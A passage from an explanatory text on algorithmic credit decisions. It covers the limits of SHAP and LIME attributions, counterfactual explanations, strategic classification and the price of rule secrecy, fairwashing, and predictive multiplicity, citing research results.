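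Someone who sees only the −0.5 has to give the same answer for both models. Let $h(\phi)$ be the probability that a reader who sees the attribution $\phi$ concludes that a raise hurts. Specificity is the probability that she avoids this conclusion when a raise in fact helps, and sensitivity is the probability that she reaches it when a raise does hurt, each taken for the least favourable model. If she always answers "hurts", she is right about D and wrong about C. If she tosses a coin, she has an even chance with each. In no case can the two probabilities add up to more than 1, which is the theorem's conclusion:

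$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)\le 1-\mathrm{Sens}(h).$$

A reader who ignored the explanation and guessed would do equally well. The theorem holds for any applicant, any input and any two ways the model might behave within a chosen distance $\delta$ of the applicant's value, under two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary around that value and part of the comparison group lies outside the range $\pm\delta$. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with a shape made of two straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

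The proof relies on changing the model's outputs away from the applicant. Completeness ties the attribution to the model's average output over the comparison group, so these changes can produce any attribution without affecting the model's behaviour near the applicant. For instance, if model C gave 0 instead of 1 at incomes of 20 and 60, income's attribution would change from −0.5 to +0.5, though the model's outputs between 35 and 45 would stay the same.

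This worst-case result shows that a misleading pair of models exists, but not how often a bank would train one. Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse a family of very simple curves, $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn at random. Under their assumptions about the comparison group, the attribution has the opposite sign to the model's slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

### Replies to the theorem, and a test

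The result does not apply to linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the products. In these models, an input's attribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so anyone who knows that difference can recover the weight. The sign of the attribution alone can still mislead. An applicant who earns 10,000 less than average gets a negative attribution for income even if the model always favors higher income. An applicant who earns exactly the average gets an attribution of zero, however heavily the model weights income.

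A lender could also force its model never to lower a score when income rises. That rules out model D, but we then know from the constraint alone that a raise won't lower the score, so the attribution adds nothing. Even together, the two don't show how much a raise would help. If such a model gives 0 at an income of 20, 0.5 at 40 and 1 at 60, income's attribution for our applicant is zero whether the output is flat around 40 or climbs steeply there.

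Methods that describe the model only near the applicant's record are more promising. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the model's slope at her exact record is always a reliable guide to sufficiently small changes. LIME is also local, though how local depends on the width $\sigma$. Fitted to incomes of 35, 40 and 45, its line for model C rises by 0.02 per thousand, so it correctly predicts that the raise to 45 would add 0.1. Fitted with equal weight to all five incomes in the table, the line rises by only about 0.001 per thousand, and the applicant would conclude that her income hardly matters.

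The most direct reply is to skip the attribution and run the model on the changed record. Suppose the model's output cannot change faster than a known rate $L$, and the question is whether it moves by at least $\varepsilon$ when an input changes by up to $\delta$. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that $n$ random trials never raise a false alarm and catch a real effect with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

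With $L=1$, a 5 per cent change in the input and an effect of 1 per cent, five trials are enough to detect a single input's effect 92 per cent of the time. For ten inputs that may act together, the paper gives a figure of about 20,000 trials to succeed over 90 per cent of the time, and the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Operators can compute these explanations quickly. On a laptop in 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds to explain a decision by a model made of a thousand decision trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the case. Applicants usually have no access to the model, and Huang and Grote point out that unlimited access would let people reconstruct it or infer private information from its outputs. A small number of trials could still let applicants find out whether one particular change would have helped, which is what they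 are most likely to want to know.

Bilodeau and colleagues also checked whether the problem appears in models not designed to mislead. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular data sets (credit approvals, wines, chess positions, abalone and proteins) and three image data sets. For 20 cases per data set, they used the attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. They then moved one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range in either direction and compared the model's actual response with the predictions.

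SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these comparisons. Simple slopes and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method stayed near guessing on images. The networks for tables were small, and only one of the eight data sets concerned lending.

The first task may also understate how useful SHAP can be. The test used the rule that a large positive attribution means more of the input would help. This rule is wrong for many people even when the model is linear, as it was for the applicant with below-average income. A reader who considered whether a person's value was above or below average might have done better. But Bilodeau and colleagues chose the rule because published applications use it, so the test does show what happens when people read attributions in the usual way.

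### Acting on a counterfactual

The impossibility theorem does not apply to counterfactual explanations, because the search for one runs the model on the changed record. "With an income of 45,000 you would have been accepted" is either true or false of the model. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions an applicant has to make if she treats such a statement as advice.

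An explanation that tells someone which input to change assumes that the change corresponds to something the person can do. Suppose a lender looks at income and time in the current job, and tells an applicant that 5,000 more income would have been enough. If he moves to a better-paid job, his time in the job drops to zero and the lender may refuse him again. If he stays and waits for a raise, both inputs improve, so he may need less than 5,000. The explanation never mentioned time in the job, so it gave him no way to know that changing jobs could hurt his application.

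The scale for comparing inputs is also arbitrary from the applicant's point of view. An extra year in a job may count as much as 5,000 of income in one lender's data and 10,000 in a competitor's, so the two lenders could name different inputs to the same person. Neither figure reflects how hard it would be for him to earn more or stay in his job another year. Barocas and colleagues would prefer a scale based on how hard each change actually is, but that differs from person to person.

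The advice also ignores the rest of the applicant's life. Someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance should not stay put just because a lender values long employment. The advice assumes that the model will be the same when he reapplies, but lenders retrain their models. It assumes that more of a good thing always helps, but a model might give higher scores to people who have been in their job for two to four years than to those who have stayed for five, so an applicant who overshoots ends up worse off. It also assumes that the only possible results are yes and no, so a borrower may learn how to qualify for an expensive loan and never find out that a different change would have got her a cheap one. The lender can compute the explanation for whichever interest rate is most profitable to it.

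Wachter and colleagues propose to deal with retraining by treating a counterfactual as a promise. If the applicant makes the recommended change, the lender must accept her, even if its retrained model would reject her. The other problems are harder to fix. Barocas and colleagues describe an "autonomy paradox" in which the lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans to give her advice that fits her life, but collecting that information would invade the privacy that autonomy depends on. The lender could instead offer many counterfactuals and let her choose, but enough of them would reveal the model, and firms that want to keep it secret would refuse.

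This second difficulty arises only if the model is secret. With SCHUFA's published points table, anyone who has her own file can work out every possible counterfactual and pick the one that is easiest for her. The table doesn't remove the other problems, since moving house or opening an account may affect several criteria at once.

A search for the easiest change can produce useful advice, but Barocas and colleagues note that it may hide the factors that weighed most heavily in the decision, including ones that nobody can change. In the law-school example, race appeared in the explanations for the two black students because the search was free to alter it. Methods designed for recourse avoid recommending impossible changes, and a search that followed this rule would have told both students only about their exam scores.

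Huang and Grote add that a single decision has many true counterfactuals, and that the one a person needs for a complaint is rarely the one she needs for advice. They imagine a woman who would still have been rejected if only her race or only her sex had been different, but who would have got an interview as a white man. Ruling out discrimination would therefore require testing combinations of characteristics as well as each one alone, and the number of combinations roughly doubles with each characteristic added. An operator that chooses which counterfactuals to send can leave out the ones that reflect badly on it.

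### What an explanation can prove about a decision

Selbst and Barocas argued in 2018 that explanations can help people contest a decision when they clash with common sense. Freiesleben, Meding and König examine how much such a clash can establish. They found that a decision tree trained on the German Credit data, a set of 1,000 past loans, refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same applicant for 1,382. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight. Both results clash with common sense, because asking for more money should hardly make a borrower safer.

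The case is extreme, because they searched all the refused applicants for the one with the nearest counterfactual. The tree was also poor. It classified 68 per cent of the test cases correctly, and approving everybody would have done better, since 70 per cent of the loans in the data were good. Even so, we cannot tell from the clash whether the lender should have approved the loan of 1,344 or refused the loan of 1,382.

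Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a decision or a model can be wrong. Here $p(x)$ is the true probability of repayment among people with record $x$. As before, $\hat p$ is the model's estimate and $\tau$ is the lender's threshold.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The lender refused someone who would have repaid, or accepted someone who would not | Facts the model did not consider |
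| Epistemic | The model's estimate from the recorded data and the true probability for her correct data fall on different sides of $\tau$ | Wrong data; disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestable | The model decides wrongly about some record close to hers | A counterfactual or anchor that clashes with a sound rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The estimate is off for some record close to hers | A LIME weight that clashes with a sound rule of thumb |

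Only the top two levels concern the decision about the applicant herself. The proof for counterfactuals assumes that the applicant and a nearly identical person should get the same decision. If a counterfactual shows that the model treats them differently, at least one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the other person's.

For each method, Freiesleben and colleagues construct a case where the clash occurs and the decision about the applicant is correct. Suppose a single number $x$ between 0 and 1 describes an applicant and equals the true probability of repayment, and the threshold for acceptance is 0.5. The lender's model predicts a probability of $2x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and $2-2x$ after it, so it accepts everyone between 0.25 and 0.75, when it should accept everyone from 0.5 upwards.

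| Method | Applicant | Clash | Actual error nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.2, rightly refused | The model accepts someone at 0.26 | The lender should refuse at 0.26 too |
| LIME | 0.6, rightly accepted | The line slopes down, though a higher $x$ means a safer borrower | The estimate at 0.55 is 0.9 instead of 0.55 |
| Anchors | 0.55, rightly accepted | The rule "accept between 0.25 and 0.75" includes people below 0.5 | The lender should refuse at 0.49 |

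In the LIME case, the line matches the model perfectly and every decision within 0.1 of the applicant is correct. Only the estimates are wrong. If the line fits badly, the clash may not prove even that the estimates are wrong.

All of this assumes that common sense is right, and sometimes it isn't. A lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign a contract. Very high incomes can go with irregular self-employment, so a model that gives applicants with such incomes slightly lower scores may reflect a real pattern.

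Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside, which limits the scope of their result. A black applicant who learns that she would have been accepted if she were white has a complaint that does not depend on whether she would have repaid. Huang and Grote count such a counterfactual as sufficient grounds. They also set a lower bar, requiring only that the evidence trigger a review. Evidence that a loan would be rated safer if it were larger might well meet that bar, even though it could not settle the review.

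The three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues accept as grounds for reversal come with theorems of their own. The one on predictive multiplicity concerns models that result from the same careful training process and differ only in arbitrary or debatable choices. If a share $q$ of them would accept the applicant, a lender that draws one at random misjudges her with a probability of at least

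$$\min(q,\,1-q).$$

This is where the 40 per cent in the earlier example of ten models came from. It is the risk the lender took when it picked a model, and it is easy to mistake it for the probability that her refusal was wrong. If refusing her was correct, the six models that refuse her are right and the four that accept her are the mistaken ones. The theorem therefore shows that the lender's method is unreliable for people like her, which is a strong argument for a second look, but the split alone cannot show which side is right. (How often equally accurate models disagree in practice is a question for tests on real data.)

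The case is clearer when the data are wrong. If the applicant can prove her true data and the model would accept her with them, the refusal was an error, provided the model itself is correct. The lender could deny this only by rejecting its own model. However, an explanation is an inefficient way to find such mistakes. In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because of a clerical error in her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would alert her only if it happened to mention that ratio, but she could spot the error at once if the bank showed her the figures it had on file.

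Only evidence that the model ignores, such as the savings of the man with 300,000 euros, reaches the normative level. For such evidence, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that decisions based on more information are, on average, wrong no more often than decisions based on less, as long as the lender makes the best possible use of the information in both cases. An extra fact can still mislead in a particular case. Lenders also rarely have a model that can take in whatever fact an applicant brings, so in practice the applicant has to negotiate. This reverses the usual roles, because the applicant has to explain to the lender why, for example, having savings makes repayment likely.

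## Models of what happens when some people know the rules and others do not

People usually bring new evidence to a lender after a refusal, but some try to learn the lender's rule before they apply and change something about themselves to meet it. Computer scientists study this behaviour under the name *strategic classification*. In their models, an operator sets a rule, people spend money or effort altering their records to get a better result, and those changes make the rule more or less accurate.

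Suppose a lender accepts everyone who scores at least 600. Anna, Bilal and Clara are equally creditworthy, and each scores 590. Each can gain up to 15 points at a cost of 1 per point.

| Applicant | Believes the threshold is | Response | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 600 | Gains 10 points | 10 | Accepted |
| Bilal | 595 | Gains 5 points | 5 | Refused |
| Clara | 620 | Does not try, as she cannot gain 30 | 0 | Refused |

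The three differ only in what they believe. Bilal does worst, because he pays and still gets no loan.

Most of the models describe such choices with one formula. A person with record $x$ presents whichever record $x'$ maximises

$$\hat f(x')-c(x,x').$$

Here $\hat f(x')$ is 1 if she believes the lender would accept $x'$ and 0 if not, and $c$ is the cost of the change as a share of what the loan is worth to her. Nobody spends more on getting a loan than it is worth to them, so the 15-point limit in our example means each of them values the loan at about 15 points.

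### The case for secrecy

In *The algorithm game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) describe gaming in credit scoring, job markets and criminal investigation. An algorithm estimates something hard to measure, such as reliability, from easier-to-measure proxies. People change the proxies, and the designers change the algorithm in response. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) reports that most firms have kept their algorithms opaque and cite gaming as the reason.

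The argument for secrecy is strongest for fraud detection. Suppose a bank reviews every transfer above 5,000. If it publishes that limit, a thief can avoid review by sending 4,900 twice. Splitting a transfer costs almost nothing and does not make the thief more honest, and lowering the limit would not solve the problem because the thief could split the money further. Most honest customers lose little if the limit stays secret, because they have no reason to plan around it.

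Credit is different, because raising a score usually takes money or effort and a lender can prepare for it. Hardt and colleagues showed this in a 2016 paper that started much of this research. Suppose our lender wants to accept everyone whose unaltered score is at least 585, and knows that people can raise their scores by up to 15 points. It can publish a threshold of 600, which everyone at 585 or above can reach and nobody below can. The lender then makes no mistakes, even though people adapt to the published rule.

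Hardt and colleagues also wrote that "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", since rules leak and outsiders can infer them from results. In Germany, a campaign collected data from volunteers to reconstruct SCHUFA's credit score while the formula was still secret. This weakens the case for secrecy even in fraud detection, because a thief can send test transfers until one triggers a review.

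### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens when a lender prepares for gaming in this way but keeps its rule secret. Applicants then have to guess the rule from the results of other people. Let $\mathrm{err}(f,g)$ be the share of people the lender misjudges when it uses rule $f$ and people adapt to rule $g$. The price of opacity is

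$$\mathrm{POP}=\mathrm{err}(f,\hat f)-\mathrm{err}(f,f),$$

the extra error that arises because people adapt to their guess $\hat f$ and not to the real rule.

If the lender wants everyone who scores 585 or higher, all three applicants qualify. They would all pay 10 and get the loan if the threshold were published, but the lender would turn two of them away if it were secret, so the price of opacity is 2/3. If the lender instead wants only people who score 600 without making any changes, accepting Anna is a mistake, but secrecy prevents two more such mistakes. The price of opacity is then −2/3, which means secrecy helps the lender.

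Ghalme and colleagues prove that when this lender keeps its rule secret, the only people whose results change are those it would have accepted under a published rule and now refuses. The price of opacity is therefore the share of all people who are qualified and lose out minus the share who are unqualified and lose out. The published rule would have accepted those unqualified people by mistake, so their share cannot exceed that rule's error rate, $\mathrm{err}(f,f)$. Secrecy must therefore make the lender less accurate whenever it changes the result for a share of people greater than $2\,\mathrm{err}(f,f)$.

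A one-point mistake about the threshold can change many results. If everyone believes it is 599, people with scores from 585 to 599 all stop at 599, and the lender refuses them all. If everyone believes it is 601, only those at the bottom of the range give up, and the rest raise their scores one point more than they needed to.

To see how large the price might be in lending, Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American platform on which people lend to each other. They trained a gaming-resistant rule on six facts, such as the length of a person's credit history, and calculated how applicants would respond after seeing some other people's results. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few results, and by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. With few results to go on, about half of the qualified people whom the lender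 would have accepted under a published rule got a refusal. (Here "qualified" means that Prosper's own risk grade was good, which is not the same as repaying.)

Prosper also used to have a social network, so the researchers could work out what particular users would have learned from their contacts. One user would have got the loan on her true record, but only one of her contacts had got one. Their results misled her about the rule, and she lost the loan because of the changes she made to her record. A well-connected user correctly concluded that she did not need to change anything.

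Secrecy can also make it harder for an operator to improve its rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models an operator that revises its rule as people arrive one by one. If the rule is secret, people respond to an average of past rules, much as students look at last year's admission cutoffs. Each past rule counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one that followed it. In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the number of mistakes by a factor on the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or of $k$, the largest number of different true records that people could alter to look the same. When $\gamma=0.9$, $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 10.

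The factor $k$ appears because people who know they cannot pass leave their records alone, so the operator sees the truth about them. People who are guessing may alter their records even when it does not help, and the operator then learns less from each mistake. This disadvantage of secrecy applies to operators that are still learning. An operator that started with a perfect rule and never changed it would make no mistakes in this model, with or without secrecy.

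### Telling people part of the rule

An operator can also publish several possible rules and use one of them. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, give the example of a firm that announces a job interview on either problem-solving or algorithms, without saying which. They assume people are cautious and change their records only if the new record would pass under every listed rule.

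One test used artificial data in which no single straight line separated the qualified from the unqualified. The best published rule was 88.4 per cent accurate after people adapted to it. Giving people a list of two possible rules instead raised accuracy to 94.5 per cent, and a list of three raised it to 99.2 per cent. Qualified people just short of the line could easily meet all three conditions, while most unqualified people could not. The data suited the method unusually well, so these figures show what partial disclosure can achieve rather than what a bank should expect.

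Being vague about only the threshold has much less effect. If our lender announced only that its threshold was between 595 and 620, cautious applicants would aim for 620, and none of the three would try. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that this vagueness has the same effect as making changes more expensive, and that it cannot raise the best accuracy the lender could reach.

Hikri and Rosenfeld's test on American census data, where the task was to predict who had a job, helps to explain why Ghalme's lender did so badly. When they designed a rule for full disclosure and made it vague afterwards, its accuracy quickly fell to 50 per cent, no better than chance. Accuracy rose with vagueness, up to a point, if they designed the rule and the vagueness together. They suggest that regulators limit how vague an operator may be and let it choose within that limit.

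Partial information can also affect groups differently. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, give everyone a noisy version of the rule's weights. If people take it at face value, their average net benefit when the rule uses a single fact is

$$\frac{\theta^2-\sigma^2}{2a},$$

where $\theta$ is the true weight, $\sigma$ the amount of noise and $a$ how costly it is for them to change. People with a low $a$ gain most when the information is good and lose most when it is bad, because they spend more on acting on it. If people instead combine the noisy information with what they already believed, the gap between groups is often smallest at a middle level of transparency. But a small gap is not always good news for the poorer group. In the formula, noise narrows the gap at first, while making both groups worse off.

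### Who pays for a rule that resists gaming

Our lender makes no mistakes with a threshold of 600 if everyone knows it, but a qualified person with 590 points still has to pay 10 to get a loan she already deserved. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average of such costs among qualified people the *social burden*. They prove that whenever an operator is more accurate than it would be if it ignored gaming, the burden is also higher. A lender that ignored gaming would set the threshold at 585. Qualified people would then pay nothing, but the lender would also accept unqualified people who started with as few as 570 points.

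The burden can fall unevenly. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A higher threshold therefore widens the gap in burden between the two groups, even if raising a score by a point is equally hard for everyone. The researchers also count poor access to information as a burden. For example, many high-achieving students from poor families do not apply to selective American colleges, although financial aid would often make those colleges cheaper for them.

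Publishing the rule does not remove these differences. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) assumes that everyone knows the rule but some people can adapt to it more easily. Suppose wealthier applicants can raise their scores by 15 points and poorer ones by only 5, and the lender wants to accept everyone whose original score is at least 585. The right threshold is 600 for wealthier applicants and 590 for poorer ones, but the lender has to use the same one for both. If it chooses 595, it accepts wealthier applicants with original scores of 580 to 584, who do not qualify, and refuses poorer applicants with original scores of 585 to 589, who do. Hu and colleagues prove that the only errors any sensible threshold makes are accepting unqualified wealthier applicants and refusing qualified poorer ones.

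Hu and colleagues found cases in which a subsidy to help the poorer group adapt left both groups worse off and benefited only the operator. The subsidy cannot hurt anyone if the threshold stays the same, but the operator can respond by raising it, and then everyone has to do more to reach it.

### When disclosure leads to real improvement

Anna might gain her 10 points by paying an overdue bill or by opening a credit card she does not need. Paying the bill improves her creditworthiness, which the score is supposed to measure. Opening the card changes only the score, which is gaming. Hu and colleagues, like Ghalme and Milli, treat every change as gaming, so in their models a person's creditworthiness stays the same whatever she does.

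Whether a published rule encourages improvement or gaming depends largely on prices. Hu and colleagues show that, if costs and scores simply add up, people change the fact that earns the most points for its cost. Suppose paying a bill earns 40 points and costs 400, while opening a card earns 10 points and costs 20. The card gives five times as many points for the money, so a well-informed applicant who needs 10 points opens the card. If the lender cuts the card to one point, paying the bill becomes the better choice. Disclosure therefore leads to improvement when the cheapest way to gain points is also a real improvement, and the operator can influence this by choosing the weights.

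Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021), in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, study a case in which people can really improve. People infer a secret rule from their peers' results, so they learn only about facts that differ among those peers. If nobody an applicant knows has ever had a mortgage, she cannot learn from their scores how a mortgage would affect hers.

In this model, an operator that wants people to improve as much as possible may use a less accurate rule when groups know different parts of it. Suppose three facts matter, with true weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. One group can learn about the first and third, and the other about the second and third. Using the true weights produces a total improvement of about 1.11. Equal weights produce about 1.15, because they put more weight on the third fact, which matters least but which both groups can act on.

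Bechavod and colleagues also construct a case in which such a rule makes one group less creditworthy than before. This happens only if the groups face different patterns of cost as well. Unequal knowledge alone leads to unequal improvement. If everyone knows the rule and the operator uses the most accurate one, no group becomes less creditworthy. Bechavod and colleagues see this as a reason for a bank to be more open about its rule, even if it cares mainly about accuracy.

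*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, by the legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg, concludes that people can game algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. Anyone who claims that people could game a particular system should be able to say how closely its proxies follow what the operator cares about, how easily people can change them, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions. By these tests, a clean payment record is a good proxy, since the main way to get one is to pay one's bills, while the size of a bank transfer is a poor one.

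Operators may have other motives for warning about gaming. Strandburg told NYU Law that the argument sometimes seemed to be an excuse for avoiding a debate about trade secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg, in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), propose that large disparities between social groups, or errors that mostly go one way, should create a presumption in favour of more disclosure, which the operator could rebut. The chance to rebut matters because, in Hu's model, a lender that publishes its rule and tries to be accurate still makes errors that favour the wealthier group.

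### What the models leave out

All of these results come from proofs or simulations. The loan requests and credit scores are real, but the researchers calculated how people would respond to a rule, usually assuming they choose the best response to what they believe. Milli and colleagues say real people are unlikely to do this. Some applicants will not try to reach the threshold even when they know it, so a published rule would help them less than the models predict.

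The models also do not account for errors in a person's file. The woman with the wrong address date could raise her score by having it corrected, but the models would treat that correction like any other change that takes money or effort. They can therefore be used to study recourse but not contestation.

The operators in these models all know their own rules. Even Ghalme's lender, which does not know what applicants believe, knows exactly how it scores them. But a lender that buys its scores from a credit bureau may know only its own threshold. Because it has never seen the formula, it cannot work out how many points people could gain by gaming it, so it cannot adjust its threshold to account for this. It also cannot tell whether an applicant whose score has just risen has become a safer borrower or has only found an easy way to gain points.

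## Tests of explanation methods and of simpler models on real data

A lender that cannot understand its own scoring model can still run an explanation method on it and copy the results into its letters. Researchers can check how reliable such results are without the lender's help by training a model on public records of real people, explaining its decisions with several methods, and comparing the explanations with one another or with what the model does. Bilodeau and colleagues used this approach and found that SHAP mostly did little better than guessing. The best-known experiments date from 2019 to 2022, and later work has confirmed some of their findings and qualified others.

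### Methods that disagree about the same decision

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Twenty-one had often seen two methods explain the same decision differently. One data scientist recalled a refused loan where one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against the refusal.

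The researchers turned such complaints into measures. Suppose one method ranks our refused applicant's main reasons as inquiries, address and mortgage, and another ranks them as address, inquiries and instalment loans. Two of the three reasons appear on both lists, so "feature agreement" is 2/3. No reason is in the same place on both lists, so "rank agreement" is 0.

They then applied six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, to models trained on tables, news articles and photographs. One table covered 4,937 defendants with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. A neural network learned to predict the COMPAS rating from seven facts, such as age and number of earlier offences. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods ranked these facts in roughly opposite order for several defendants. The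 methods generally disagreed more on the German Credit data, which have 20 inputs.

Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For example, SHAP compares an applicant's income with the average, while the model's slope describes the effect of a small raise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the most common reports of disagreement compare methods that compute different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". This probably explains part of Krishna's result, since four of the six methods use the model's slopes. The explanation doesn't help an applicant much, because she can't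 tell from the word "income" in a letter which quantity the lender computed.

Newer tests suggest that explanation methods agree more on which inputs matter than on their order. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs for a credit-risk model but ranked those eight quite differently. LIME's top input, home ownership, came eleventh in SHAP. The five largest inputs made up 67 per cent of the total SHAP attribution, so a letter with four reasons, like the American sample letter, could easily leave out a third of what moved a score.

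The way a lender prepares its data can change how a decision is explained. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) replaced exact ages with age bands and kept the same classifier. At most 5.8 per cent of decisions changed, but between 45 and 94 per cent of people, depending on the set-up, got the same decision with a very different SHAP explanation. The order of the inputs hardly changed and the top three stayed the same, so a letter naming only the main reasons would have been much the same, but a report giving a number for each reason would have differed.

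### Fairwashing

These experiments assume that the operator wants an accurate explanation. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues studied how a dishonest operator could present a fair-looking explanation or substitute for an unfair model, a practice they called *fairwashing*. Using real data sets, they searched short lists of if-then rules and found some that closely copied an unfair model while treating groups much more equally than the model did.

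A simpler substitute for a model can match most of its decisions and still hide a gap between groups. Suppose a model accepts 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women. A substitute that refuses 50 more of the men and accepts 50 more of the women accepts 250 of each, which removes the 20-point gap. It still matches the model on 900 of the 1,000 people, so the operator can truthfully call it 90 per cent faithful. Measuring faithfulness separately for men and women would not reveal the problem, because it is 90 per cent in both groups. An auditor would need the model's real decisions to see that the mismatches go in opposite directions.

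Slack and colleagues attacked the explanation methods in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Both methods rely on altered copies of a person's data, and many of these copies resemble no real person. A model can therefore discriminate among real people but behave harmlessly on the copies, and the explanation then mainly reflects the harmless behaviour.

The two experiments show that an auditor who receives only explanations cannot rule this out, but one who can run the model on real records has a good chance of catching it. Neither experiment is evidence that any lender has done this.

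### Equally accurate models that decide differently

An honest operator still has to pick one model out of many that fit its data equally well. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, give a small example, which the table below recasts as lending. The lender knows two facts about each of 100 past customers. Those with exactly one of the two repaid, and the rest did not. No model that adds up points can get all four groups right, and the four best ones each get a different group wrong:

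| Group of 25 | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | Defaulted | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Long-held job only | Repaid | Accept | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| Own home only | Repaid | Accept | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Both facts | Defaulted | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

All four models are 75 per cent accurate, and any two of them disagree about 50 people. Marx and colleagues measure this disagreement in two ways. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one of the near-best models, which here is everyone. *Discrepancy* is the largest share whose decision would change if the operator switched to one other model, which here is half.

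They then examined eight sets of American criminal records and considered all linear models whose error rate was within one percentage point of the best. Ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 per cent. For rearrests in the COMPAS records, ambiguity was 44 per cent and discrepancy was 17 per cent. Predictions of violent crime conflicted for 72.9 per cent of African-Americans and 37.2 per cent of white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) later reported conflicting rearrest predictions for 98 per cent of Hispanic people, 49 per cent of white people and 39 per cent of African-Americans.

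More recent evidence from a system in use is milder. Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk score called RisCanvi since 2009 to help decide matters such as parole. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 points tables that performed almost equally well, using the records of past prisoners, and applied them to people released in 2019. Two tables drawn at random classified 91 per cent of these people the same way, although the weights in the tables differed a great deal. All 78 gave the same result for nearly 70 per cent. Most of the others were close to the threshold.

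The Catalan and American figures are not directly comparable. Marx and colleagues searched all linear models for conflicts, while Singh and Castillo collected a limited number and required each to treat groups similarly and to lower the risk score when a prisoner made progress. When Marx and colleagues tried a simpler collection of models on the COMPAS rearrest records, they found an ambiguity of 10 per cent instead of 44. The 30 per cent in Catalonia is therefore better read as a minimum.

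*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each person a conflict ratio, which is the share of near-equal models that disagree with the majority about her. The ratio equals the $\min(q,1-q)$ in the theorem on predictive multiplicity, so it is 0 if all models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. In a test on artificial data, half of the people were true toss-ups. Training 200 models, each on a random resample of the records, came much closer to finding all the conflict than training 10,000 models on the same records with different settings, which missed much of it. An operator that varies only the model settings may therefore report less conflict than there is.

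Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell applicants how much the models disagree about their case. Singh and Castillo go further by proposing to give each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the near-equal tables assigns. They compared this policy with CatBoost, a complex model that combines many decision trees and that auditors had recommended for Catalonia. The policy wrongly rated 28 per cent of non-reoffenders as risky, against 47 per cent for CatBoost, but it missed 31 per cent of reoffenders, against 12 per cent. Since most of the people released did not reoffend, the policy was still right more often overall, in 71 per cent of cases against 64. A lender that accepted everyone whom any near-equal model would accept would face a similar trade-off, but would pay for the extra mistakes itself.

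### The same refusal for different reasons

Two models can also make the same prediction about a person but have different explanations. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions, using 24 data sets. In 35.4 per cent of them, the SHAP rankings of the inputs differed substantially. Models of the same type mostly had similar rankings, and the differences arose mainly between types. In an example from the paper, a tree-based model and a linear model both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions in the first model's explanation and age in the second's.

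SHAP may have described both models correctly. A linear model gives each fact a fixed weight, while a tree-based model can let the effect of one fact depend on another, so the two can reach the same answer in different ways. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports an older case in which two credit-scoring models made identical predictions for everyone in the data, although gender influenced one and the other relied on facts such as income and tax history.

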